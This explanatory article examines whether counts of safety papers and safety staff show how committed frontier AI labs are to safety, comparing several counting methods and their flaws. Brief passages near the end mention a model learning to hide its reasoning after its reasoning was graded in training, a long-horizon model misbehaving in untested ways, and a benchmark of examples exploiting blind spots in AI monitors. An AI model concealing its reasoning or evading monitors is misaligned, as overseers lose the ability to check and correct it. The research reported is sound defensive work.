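# Alignment publication counts and safety staffing as measures of AI lab commitment

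## What paper counts and safety headcounts are supposed to show

People outside an artificial intelligence company use publication counts and safety headcounts to judge how seriously the company takes safety. The first is the number of safety research papers the company has published, and the second is the number of people who work on safety there. Many outsiders also look at which safety advisers the company has taken on.

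The companies in question are the frontier AI labs, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This takes enormous computing power, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) focuses on companies that use tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train a model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, covers nine companies: the American-owned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the Chinese DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and the French Mistral.

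For Delaney and colleagues, alignment generally means making an AI system act as its developer intends. Safe AI development is the broader goal of building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, whether by accident or through misuse. An aligned model can still be dangerous if misused, so safety research includes work on preventing models from giving people instructions for making weapons, even where that work has little to do with alignment. Other typical topics are mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's internal workings into concepts people can understand) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people can no longer check unaided). Capabilities research is research whose main effect is to make AI systems more able or more useful. Some work advances both safety and capabilities, so the boundary between them is not sharp.

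### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders want to know how committed a lab is to safety, meaning how willing it is to give up money, speed or freedom of action for it. A lab that holds back a profitable model for three months because a test came out badly has shown some commitment. Governments and companies also use "commitments" to mean promises. "Pledges" is a better word for those, since a company can make a promise without being willing to give up anything to keep it.

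Outsiders cannot observe a lab's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and the decisions that would reveal it mostly happen in private. Even large financial disclosures leave much of this unclear. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that the filing showed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Readers cannot tell from that total how much of the computing will go to safety. Companies also write filings with investors in mind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a likely motive is that this willingness may put off investors, even if it attracts safety-minded recruits. A company can therefore understate its commitment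 as well as overstate it.

Companies' statements are weak evidence for other reasons too. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the limited public information. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what individual companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial actions and dealings with legislators.

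People look for signs of commitment that a lab gives without trying to persuade anyone. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls these "natural" signals, which organisations give off by going about their business, and distinguishes them from "artificial" signals, such as an agreement to let auditors in. The paper's objection to pledges is that every company wants the benefit of making one without having to follow through. Papers and job titles look more like natural signals, because a lab that does safety research will hire people for it and write some of it up whether or not anyone outside is counting.

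### From caring to counting

The case for counting rests on a chain of cause and effect:

1. A lab cares about safety, so it spends money, computing power and its leaders' attention on it.
2. The spending produces research and jobs.
3. Some of the research and some of the jobs become visible, as papers, blog posts, team pages and job titles.
4. Someone outside collects what is visible and counts it.

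The outsider starts from the count and has to reason back up the list to the caring. Every step can go wrong.

A lab can spend money on safety research for reasons other than concern about safety. Delaney and colleagues list three incentives that any AI company has to do this research. A good reputation probably attracts talent and customers. Regulation may require certain kinds of safety work. Some safety research also improves the product. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful. A lab whose leaders cared nothing for safety would still have all three incentives. Delaney and colleagues grant that the values of staff and leaders may add to these incentives, but they leave values out of their analysis, partly because it is unclear how values would affect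 the choice of research topics. Paper counts and headcounts can also understate a lab's commitment, because they miss sacrifices such as shelving a product out of caution.

Safety spending may not fund research or research jobs either. It may go toward protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess this practice because companies rarely disclose what they invest in it. A headcount also doesn't show how much computing power safety staff have, or whether anyone acts on their findings.

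Publication counts also miss the safety research that companies keep to themselves. Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish, such as the effort of writing a paper and the risk of helping rivals. Suppose one lab completes 100 pieces of safety research in a year and publishes 30% of them, while another completes 60 and publishes 60%. Outsiders will count 30 for the first lab and 36 for the second, and will rank the second higher even though it completed less research.

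A last difficulty with counting is how to interpret a zero. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. Two of the 30 yes-or-no questions were whether a company advances AI safety research and whether it empowers its trust and safety teams. A company scored 0 if the search found no sufficient public document from the company itself, so a 0 could mean that the company did the work but didn't disclose it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the same problem in its own work, where poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice because companies control what they disclose.

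### Proxies, costly signals and Goodhart's law

A proxy is something countable that stands in for what one wants to know but cannot measure. For example, someone might estimate how much a neighbour reads by counting the books on their shelves. This would underestimate the reading of people who use the library and overestimate that of people who buy books and never open them. A proxy's validity is how closely it tracks what it stands for, and this depends on the comparison. If one neighbour's shelves fill up over five years, that neighbour has probably been reading more. Comparing two neighbours is riskier, since one may prefer the library. Likewise, a change in one lab's paper count is better evidence than a gap between two labs with different publishing habits, as long as the first lab's habits stay the same.

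Economists have studied a stricter kind of evidence called a costly signal. Such an act is informative because a lab that did not care about safety would find it too expensive to imitate. The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which applicants know how productive they are but employers do not. In the simplest version, education teaches nothing useful but takes less productive people more effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to a cost of 0.75 for a productive person and 1.5 for an unproductive one. The extra 1 in pay leaves the productive person 0.25 better off but would leave the unproductive person 0.5 worse off. Only productive people therefore get degrees, so employers are right to believe that graduates are better workers.

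This works only if the reward lies between the two costs. Macmillan's *16.4 Signaling to Solve Asymmetric Information Problems*, a textbook chapter, states the condition as a difference between types of sender in the net benefit of sending the signal. Its everyday example is a warranty, since a firm that makes washing machines can promise free repairs cheaply only if the machines are reliable. Later researchers extended the theory to other settings. The Nobel Prize's page on the economist, *A. Michael Spence*, gives the example of companies that pay dividends to show investors that they are profitable.

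Expense alone therefore doesn't prove commitment. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A hundred safety researchers at, say, a million dollars a year each would cost less than a thousandth of that annually. A company with that much money could employ them purely for its reputation. Losing scarce computing power or several months' lead over a competitor would hurt it much more, but paper counts and headcounts don't measure those losses.

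The Future of Life Institute makes a better argument for papers. It writes that companies that share their safety findings "signal a commitment to safety that goes beyond proprietary interests". The argument seems to be that publishing gives something away. A lab that wants everybody's systems to be safe loses little when a rival adopts its method, while a lab that wants only its own advantage loses more. Spence's model requires this difference. But the difference exists only for findings that a rival could use, which a company has the most reason to withhold. Published work therefore probably leans towards findings that companies lose little by sharing.

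CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defined costly signals somewhat differently in 2023, as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. It distinguished four mechanisms. A company ties its hands by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. It sinks costs by paying at the outset, for instance for a testing facility. It pays instalment costs over time, as with continuing checks on a system. It pays reducible costs up front but can earn them back, and CSET's examples include investment in more interpretable models. A finished paper fits best under sunk costs, since the company can't recover what it spent. A safety team is closer to an instalment cost, because the company has to keep paying for it. The company can stop at any time, so last year's headcount is poor evidence about next year's.

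Paper counts and safety headcounts also tend to become less informative once people start to rely on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone uses it as a means of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997, quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, a FORRT glossary entry for researchers: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam marks, for example, are a good guide to what pupils know until a school's funding depends on them. Teachers then drill pupils for the exam, and marks rise faster than knowledge does.

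FORRT applies the prediction to the metrics academics use to judge one another, and it extends easily to AI labs. A lab that knows recruits look at its safety papers can split one study into two papers, or put the word "safety" in the title of a paper it would have written anyway. It can also move product staff onto a team with "safety" in its name. A lab could do all this without much cynicism and without being any more committed to safety. Wang and colleagues scored companies only on their own disclosures, and defended this as fairer because it lets companies control their scores. It is fair in that sense, but it also lets a company raise its score by writing more documents.

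### Who uses the numbers

These counts appear most visibly in scorecards. Wang and colleagues scored each company's record on its White House pledges, from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The Future of Life Institute gives its evidence to outside experts, who assign letter grades. Its table of safety papers ranges from 46 for Anthropic to none for four of the companies. The institute also asks companies how many full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count part-time posts as fractions of full-time ones) work on technical safety. Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch compiled the original list of papers alone, and the institute then extended it. His judgement about a single paper can therefore affect a company's grade and, through it, press coverage.

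Journalists can supply evidence as well as repeat it, and the institute credits investigative reporting with revealing practices that companies had not disclosed. Job seekers have more at stake because they are deciding where to spend years of their lives. Some have friends inside a lab who can tell them things that no count shows, but the rest have to rely on the public figures.

Regulators have tools other than paper and staff counts. The White House pledges asked companies to advance safety research but named no amount, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes further and requires developers to review their safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage severe risks, at least once a year, but this requirement doesn't set a number of papers or safety staff.

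Foundations and government agencies that fund safety work have a different use for the counts, which is to avoid paying for research the labs will do anyway. Delaney and colleagues sorted the labs' papers by topic largely to help these funders. A lab's reasons for doing the research hardly matter for this purpose, so a funder can use even a count that is a poor measure of commitment to find topics the labs have left alone, provided the labs are not working on them in private.

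## How safety papers are counted, and why the totals disagree

Anyone counting a lab's safety papers has to decide where to look for papers, which ones are about safety, and which lab to credit for each. They also have to decide whether to give important papers more weight, and whether to report a plain total or divide it by something, such as the number of papers the lab published. None of these decisions has an obviously right answer, and together they can move a lab from first to last in a ranking.

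### A hand-picked list

The AI Safety Index counts papers on a hand-picked list. Zach Stein-Perlman's original list runs to July 2025. The Future of Life Institute extended it to the end of May 2026 and added five companies that he had not covered: xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. A paper qualifies if it could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. Code, data and model weights can qualify too, though labs nearly always release them with a paper. The list excludes capabilities research, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and model cards (documents that describe a newly released model).

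| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | Alibaba Cloud | xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Anthropic took the lead on this list only in 2025, because of its 20 papers that year. At the end of 2024, Google DeepMind had 24 papers, Anthropic had 18 and OpenAI had 14.

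The Future of Life Institute also revises its counts between editions. The previous edition, which covered work up to 8 November 2025, listed 34 papers for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind, 19 for OpenAI, 6 for Meta and 2 for Alibaba. Its yearly figures for Anthropic were 12 for 2023, 11 for 2024 and 9 for 2025, which add up to 32, not 34. In the newer edition, the 2023 figure has dropped to 7, which new publications cannot explain. The 2025 figure has more than doubled, although less than eight weeks of the year remained when the earlier edition closed. The institute has presumably re-dated some papers and added or dropped others. Anthropic now leads Google DeepMind by six papers, and one revision cut its 2023 figure by five, so the order of the top two labs is not very secure.

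### Where to look for papers

Delaney and colleagues counted papers from January 2022 to July 2024. They read through the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and wrote a program to search arXiv, a server where machine-learning researchers often post their papers, for titles containing certain safety-related terms. Their total rose from 61 to 80 when they corrected an error in the program in September 2024, so they had first missed almost a quarter of the papers that met their own criteria. The summary on their institute's website still gives 61. The correction hardly affected their advice to funders, since the three topics they had identified as neglected stayed the same, but it matters more to anyone who compares totals.

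Even when the code works, it misses papers whose titles lack the search terms. A reader who knew Google DeepMind's research on mechanistic interpretability could not find about half of it in the data. Most of the missing papers had no matching term in the title and no link from the company's website. The team also let each company define what counts as a paper. It included a set of short research notes because Anthropic called it a paper on its website, but Google DeepMind may use the word more strictly.

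Ready-made databases also have gaps. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) published by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It relies mainly on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, which contained no papers from Anthropic. A count based on OpenAlex alone would have given Anthropic a zero, the same score that the index gives xAI. Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites and drawing on Delaney's list. They did not do the same for Meta, and they warn that their sample probably understates companies' influence as a result.

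Stein-Perlman's list also drew partly on Delaney's. Three of the counts therefore share some of their source material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had been compiled independently.

Another approach is to first collect every paper accepted by a set of conferences, regardless of who wrote it. A public tracker released in 2026 does this for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine-learning conferences. It covers 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026, of which a language model classed 2,328 as AI safety. The collection seems reliable, because a separate count came out nearly the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of safety and ethics research at ten conferences, collected 40,885 papers from these three for 2020 to 2025, and the tracker has 41,114, about half a percent more. The drawback is that the tracker misses any work that a lab doesn't submit to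 these conferences or that they reject.

The fifth count uses only what companies list on their own websites. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (8 January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. Finke points out that adding a paper to an index is a much smaller step than putting a post on the company's front page. The sources also cover different periods. OpenAI's posts go back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, while Google DeepMind's index starts in 2023.

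### Which lab gets the credit

Researchers at AI labs often write papers with people from universities and nonprofits, so anyone counting papers by organisation needs a rule for crediting joint work. Lead attribution credits a paper only to the organisation whose authors led it. Any-affiliation attribution credits it in full to every organisation with an author on it. Fractional counting divides the credit among organisations in proportion to the number of authors from each.

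Strauss and colleagues explain their fractional rule with a paper that has four authors, two of them from OpenAI. Suppose the other two work at a university. OpenAI's credit then depends on the rule, and sometimes on whose name comes first:

| Rule | OpenAI author comes first | University author comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Lead attribution, by first author | 1 | 0 |
| First author or company website (Delaney and colleagues) | 1 | 1 if OpenAI's website carries the paper, otherwise 0 |
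| Any affiliation | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional counting | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the any-affiliation rule, the university also gets a full paper, so one paper adds two to the combined total. Under the fractional rule, the shares always add up to one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses another variant, marking a reference as industry-affiliated if an AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work at one. Two of this paper's four authors is not more than half, so it would not get the mark unless OpenAI had published it.

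The choice makes a large difference. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind has an author on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the tracker's makers credited each paper only to the organisation that appeared to have led it, Google DeepMind's figure fell to 42. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, ranked first with 48 papers, and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, ranked second with 46. Mila's figure is somewhat inflated because the makers applied the rule more loosely to non-commercial organisations. They also estimate that their search missed about a tenth of all affiliations.

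Fractional counting shrinks totals less drastically. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, it reduced the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438. The universities lost a larger proportion, which suggests that more of their co-authors worked at places outside the sample.

Each rule is biased as a measure of commitment. Under any-affiliation attribution, a lab gets credit for one employee's advice on somebody else's project. Under lead attribution, a lab gets no credit when its staff spend months mentoring outsiders, which it might well encourage if it wanted safety research to flourish everywhere. Fractional counting comes closest to measuring how much of the work a lab's own people did, but it treats all authors alike, so someone who ran the experiments for a year earns the lab no more credit than someone who commented on a draft. Stein-Perlman mostly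 left collaborations with outsiders off his list, and called this a weakness.

The totals also depend on which groups researchers count as part of a lab. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in April 2023. For papers from before the merger, Delaney and colleagues counted DeepMind's but not Brain's. Strauss and colleagues combined DeepMind with Google for the whole period they studied, so their "Google DeepMind" is a much larger organisation.

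### Which papers are about safety

The total depends most on how broadly whoever is counting defines safety. The index covers only extreme risks. Strauss and colleagues counted "safety and reliability" research, which for them includes work on privacy, social bias and the effects of products already on the market. They kept papers whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "fairness", "testing" and "evaluation", which removed about half the sample. A language model then judged the remaining papers, leaving 1,178 of the original 9,439, or 12.5%.

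The conference tracker also used a language model to sort every paper, based on its title and abstract, into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model classed only 4.2% of the papers as safety. Part of the gap between 12.5% and 4.2% comes from the different pools of papers, since the tracker covers all of machine learning, not only generative AI. Part of it also comes from the definitions. The index excludes papers about hallucinations, and the tracker puts them in a separate class. In the data from Strauss and colleagues, 55% of the papers that mention hallucinations, coding errors or factual errors count as safety and reliability research.

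Finke gave a language model less information, only the title of each item, and had it estimate how likely the item was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the estimate for safety, so a title rated 51% likely to be about safety counted in full, and one rated 49% likely wasn't counted. Titles are often uninformative, and Anthropic's list averages fewer than twenty items a year, so one misclassified title can shift its safety share for a year by five or six percentage points. For OpenAI, with about six posts a year, one can shift the share by seventeen.

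People who sort papers by hand also disagree about what counts as safety research, particularly when the work makes a model both safer and more useful. A strict sorter and a lenient one could reach very different totals from the same papers.

### Whether every paper counts the same

All five counts can give a landmark paper the same weight as a minor one. Stein-Perlman hoped to correct for this by asking safety researchers to score each paper, so he could compare labs on quality as well as quantity. He gave up because he did not expect to find enough willing scorers.

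Citations are an easier substitute, and Strauss and colleagues used them alongside paper counts. Google DeepMind published more safety and reliability papers than any other lab or university in the sample, but Anthropic and OpenAI each received more citations for theirs.

However, citation totals can depend on very few papers. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations. All of Anthropic's papers on generative AI, not only those on safety, had 8,127 in total. The missing paper would probably have been classified as safety research because its subject is alignment, and in that case including it would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in safety citations. But the paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, so its citations reflect commercial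 usefulness at least as much as any sacrifice OpenAI made for safety.

### Totals and shares

A plain total of safety papers favours large labs. After fractional counting, Strauss and colleagues found 969 papers on generative AI from Google and DeepMind together, and 62 from Anthropic. If one in twenty of the Google and DeepMind papers were about safety, that would be 48 papers, and Anthropic would have to devote more than three quarters of its papers to safety to match them. A total is the right measure of how much safety research each lab has published. For judging commitment, it helps to know what share of its research effort a lab devotes to safety, which a total cannot show.

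The usual remedy is a safety share, which is the number of safety papers divided by all papers from the same source in the same period. One table in the study by Strauss and colleagues lists 383 company papers on safety and reliability, above a row labelled as all generative AI, with 2,157. Despite its label, the second row leaves out the safety papers, since the study's overall total of 9,439 is the sum of both rows for companies and universities. The companies' safety share is therefore 383 out of 2,540, or 15.1%, rather than the 17.8% obtained by dividing 383 by 2,157. The universities' share is 11.5%.

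A share can also fall while safety work grows. If a lab publishes 10 safety papers out of 20 in one year and 15 out of 50 in the next, its safety output rises by half but its share drops from 50% to 30%. In the conference tracker, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the tracker's makers were following. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could check had one. The number of linked papers grew thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because so many other people had taken up the subject.

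The same thing may have happened at Anthropic. Finke found a clear downward trend in the safety share of its posts, while the shares of OpenAI and Google DeepMind seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation for safety dates mostly from around 2023, and that someone who judged only by today's output might rank it level with OpenAI. But Anthropic's papers in the index rose from 7 in 2023 to 11 in 2024 and 20 in 2025, the highest figure for any lab in any year. Both findings can be true if Anthropic's other output grew faster than its safety research output. Finke suggests that the people who build products such as the coding tool Claude Code may have started to publish more, while safety research remained as important inside the company. Finke's method also left out posts on a separate Anthropic website for alignment research, so the real share may have fallen less,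 or not at all.

A lab's safety share can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a lab publishes 20 safety papers and 80 others, then starts keeping 60 of the others secret from competitors. Its safety share rises from 20% to 50%, though its research hasn't changed. Strauss and colleagues found signs that both companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that it may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. Labs also differ in how much they publish on subjects unrelated to chatbots. Google DeepMind does a lot of natural science research that it can publish freely, which lowers its safety share without showing that it neglects the safety of its main models.

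Growth in the field as a whole complicates any comparison over time. The conference tracker's yearly figures are:

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
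| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

A lab whose safety papers double in two years is not necessarily outpacing the field. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose more than sevenfold, while the index's combined count for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI rose from 22 to 38. The index uses a narrower definition and a hand-picked list, so the two growth rates are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Most of the recent growth seems to have come from researchers outside the labs.

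### Why Anthropic is both first and last

The results for the three labs that appear in every count look like this:

| Count | Period | Rule for credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 to May 2026 | Hand-picked, few collaborations | Anthropic 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28 |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022 to July 2024 | First author or company website | 80 for the three labs together |
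| Strauss and colleagues, by papers | January 2020 to March 2025 | Fractional | Google DeepMind first |
| Strauss and colleagues, by citations | January 2020 to March 2025 | Fractional | Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind |
| Conference tracker | 2019 to mid-2026 | Any affiliation | Google DeepMind 107, OpenAI 74, Anthropic 51 |
| *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* | Up to 2025, from different starting years | Company's own pages | Share falling at Anthropic, rising slightly at the other two |

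Anthropic is first in the index and last of the three labs in the conference tracker, and the difference in period between the two sources explains only part of this reversal. The tracker starts in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so the other labs had a head start. But only 66 of its 2,328 safety papers date from 2019 to 2021. Google DeepMind leads Anthropic by 56 papers in the tracker, and could have built that lead by the end of 2021 only if it had an author on nearly all 66. The early years might account for more of OpenAI's lead of 23. However, three quarters of the tracker's safety papers date from 2025 and 2026, and for those years the index puts Anthropic well ahead, with 28 papers to Google DeepMind's 16 and OpenAI's 14.

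Attribution explains some of the disagreement. Google DeepMind's staff often co-author papers led by others, and the tracker's any-affiliation figure includes all of these, while Stein-Perlman left out most collaborations. But if the tracker credited each paper only to the organisation that led it, Anthropic still would not rank first. Google DeepMind ranks third under that rule, with 42 papers, and Anthropic is not among the organisations above it.

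The remaining differences, the choice of sources and the definition of safety, probably matter most. Anthropic publishes much of its safety research on its own websites, where Stein-Perlman could find it but a conference tracker would miss it. Google DeepMind grew out of an academic style of research that normally produces conference papers. The tracker also defines safety more broadly than the index does. It counts any paper on topics such as alignment training or resistance to attacks, even if the paper has little bearing on extreme risks. A broader definition tends to help a lab with a large and varied output.

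Which ranking to trust more depends on what the reader wants to know. The index is better at finding a lab's own work on the most serious dangers, but it relies on the judgement of very few people. The tracker applies one procedure to every paper, and anyone can read the model's reasons for its decisions. However, it measures how far each lab takes part in the academic field of AI safety, and a lab could score low on that and still spend heavily on safety. The order of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI changes easily with the counting rules, so a paper count alone cannot show which of the three is most committed. Different rules are much less likely to account for the gap between these three and the labs with no papers.

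### Labs that started in 2023 or later

Most counts leave out the newer labs. Delaney and colleagues chose the three companies they considered the leading developers. Finke chose the same three, partly because other companies keep less tidy lists of their publications. The index is the main source for labs that started in 2023 or later, and it gives zero to all three it covers: xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

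Many young AI companies publish very little on any subject. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team looked for papers from all 317 AI companies that had been private and worth more than a billion dollars at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted a paper only if someone at the company was its first or corresponding author. According to 许's (2026) Chinese news report, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), the team found 2,077 publications, and more than half of the companies had none. Even at companies that did publish, the work was highly concentrated. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers that met the team's standard. The study did not track blog posts or technical reports, which many start-ups prefer because peer review is slow.

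A zero in the index can therefore mean that a company publishes research but none of it is about safety, or that it hardly publishes at all. The percentage of a company's papers that are about safety would separate the two cases, since it would be 0% for a lab with 50 papers and none on safety, but undefined for a lab with no papers. The index doesn't include each company's total number of papers, so it doesn't show which case applies to xAI.

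National figures don't show how much safety research China's leading AI companies publish, because most of the Chinese groups doing this research are at universities. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. The index has four papers from Alibaba for the whole period since 2023 and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

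## Safety research that is done but not counted

Paper counts miss safety work that a lab makes public in other forms, such as blog posts and safety reports, and work that it does not publish at all. Anyone can find the public work, but unpublished work is much harder to estimate, and outsiders mostly depend on what staff say about it.

### Public work that is not a paper

Anthropic's alignment researchers run the *Alignment Science Blog* for research notes and early findings that they don't think warrant a full publication. The blog lists 37 posts for 2025, compared with 20 Anthropic papers in the AI Safety Index. For January to May 2026, it lists 16 posts, compared with 8 papers in the index.

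Adding the two figures would count some work twice, because the blog also carries summaries of full papers. Some posts aren't research, such as the announcements of a new team and a fellowship among the 37 for 2025. One project can also produce several posts. In April 2025 Anthropic published a study of whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, then released the data in a separate post. Still, even if the blog has a post for each of the index's 8 papers from early 2026, those make up only about half of its posts from those months.

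Anthropic's research pages list 51 posts from the alignment team, 35 from the interpretability team and 38 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests what AI systems are capable of. The total is 124 posts, compared with 46 papers in the index since 2023, though some posts may predate 2023 or appear under more than one team.

Finke's count left out the alignment blog. A reader listed fifteen items that were apparently missing, and Finke agreed to add the blog in a second version. Fifteen is a lot compared with the 86 Anthropic posts Finke did collect.

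OpenAI has started a similar blog. Its opening post, *Hello World*, compares it to a lab notebook and says it is for work that otherwise wouldn't have been published. Bashkansky (2025), in *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, recalled joining the company's alignment team and finding more safety research there than expected. Much of it had no place to be published because it was too short or informal for the company's main blog. Bashkansky works for OpenAI and was promoting the blog, but the account fits the blog's stated purpose.

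OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, shows what such work can look like. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems and another on documents about badly behaved ones. The two copies gave different answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. The difference mostly disappeared in more realistic tests, so the training had not made the first copy reliably better behaved. The researchers called these early negative results and shared them to encourage further work. Such a result can save another lab from repeating the experiment, but it makes an unexciting paper.

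The index has 5 OpenAI papers for January to May 2026 and probably misses some work of this kind. But counting blog posts would create another problem, because a simple tally would give them all equal weight. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, for example, includes both a method for finding the data most worth checking for safety problems and an essay by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, on the challenge of keeping AI aligned.

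Counting posts on company blogs would also understate the work of Google DeepMind, whose alignment researchers mostly post informal work on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One of these researchers argued, in the discussion below Bashkansky's announcement, that a separate website mainly attaches the company's brand to the research and so improves its reputation. If that is right, the count partly measures how much each lab cares about its brand.

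Model cards, also called system cards, are another large omission. Strauss and colleagues left them out of their data, and the index leaves them out of its list of papers, although they can contain original research. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its system cards now include research on whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. One update described how OpenAI had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. The institute uses system cards as evidence elsewhere in its grading, so the omission distorts the paper count more than the grade.

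Outsiders can care more about safety reports than about papers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that 60 UK lawmakers had objected that Google DeepMind was late in publishing its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A count of papers would not have shown the report or the delay.

Publication counts also leave out risk reports, in which a company assesses the dangers of its own models. Anthropic's report of August 2026 is not included in the company's total, though it was substantial enough for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to publish separate reviews of two of its sections.

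Some safety work leaves even less of a record. The public learned of one example through a single blog post, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's staff had begun to use a model built for long tasks, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI suspended access to the model, then built new tests, improved its alignment and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The suspension is better evidence of commitment than most papers, because OpenAI gave up the use of a model for a time.

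Labs also pay for safety research that other people publish. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute for independent researchers. Most of the resulting papers will carry the names of other institutions.

### Why labs keep safety research to themselves

Labs have much stronger reasons to keep some kinds of safety research secret than others, so a lab's choice of topics affects how much of its work outsiders see.

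A lab may withhold a safety paper because it could help attackers. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on defending models against misuse may teach people how to get past the defences. They consider mechanistic interpretability relatively unproblematic to publish, because knowing how researchers read a model's internal workings gives an attacker little help. A lab that specialises in interpretability will therefore tend to look more productive than one that specialises in defences. Labs sometimes publish despite the risk. In May 2026 Anthropic published SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of examples that exploit blind spots in the systems that monitor AI models. Other labs can use it to test their own monitors, and Anthropic presumably judged that this outweighed the help to attackers.

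Competition matters most for research that makes a model more useful as well as safer, such as work on training models with human feedback. But this was the largest category that Delaney and colleagues found, with 31 of the 80 papers, ahead of interpretability with 19. Either competition did little to discourage publication up to mid-2024, or the labs did far more of this work than they published, and the paper count is not enough to tell which.

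Delaney and colleagues also mention national security, because foreign governments can read whatever a lab publishes. This concern probably applies most to tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. A lab can report that a model passed such a test while withholding the questions, the answers and the methods that came closest to working. Months of research may then appear publicly as only a paragraph in a system card.

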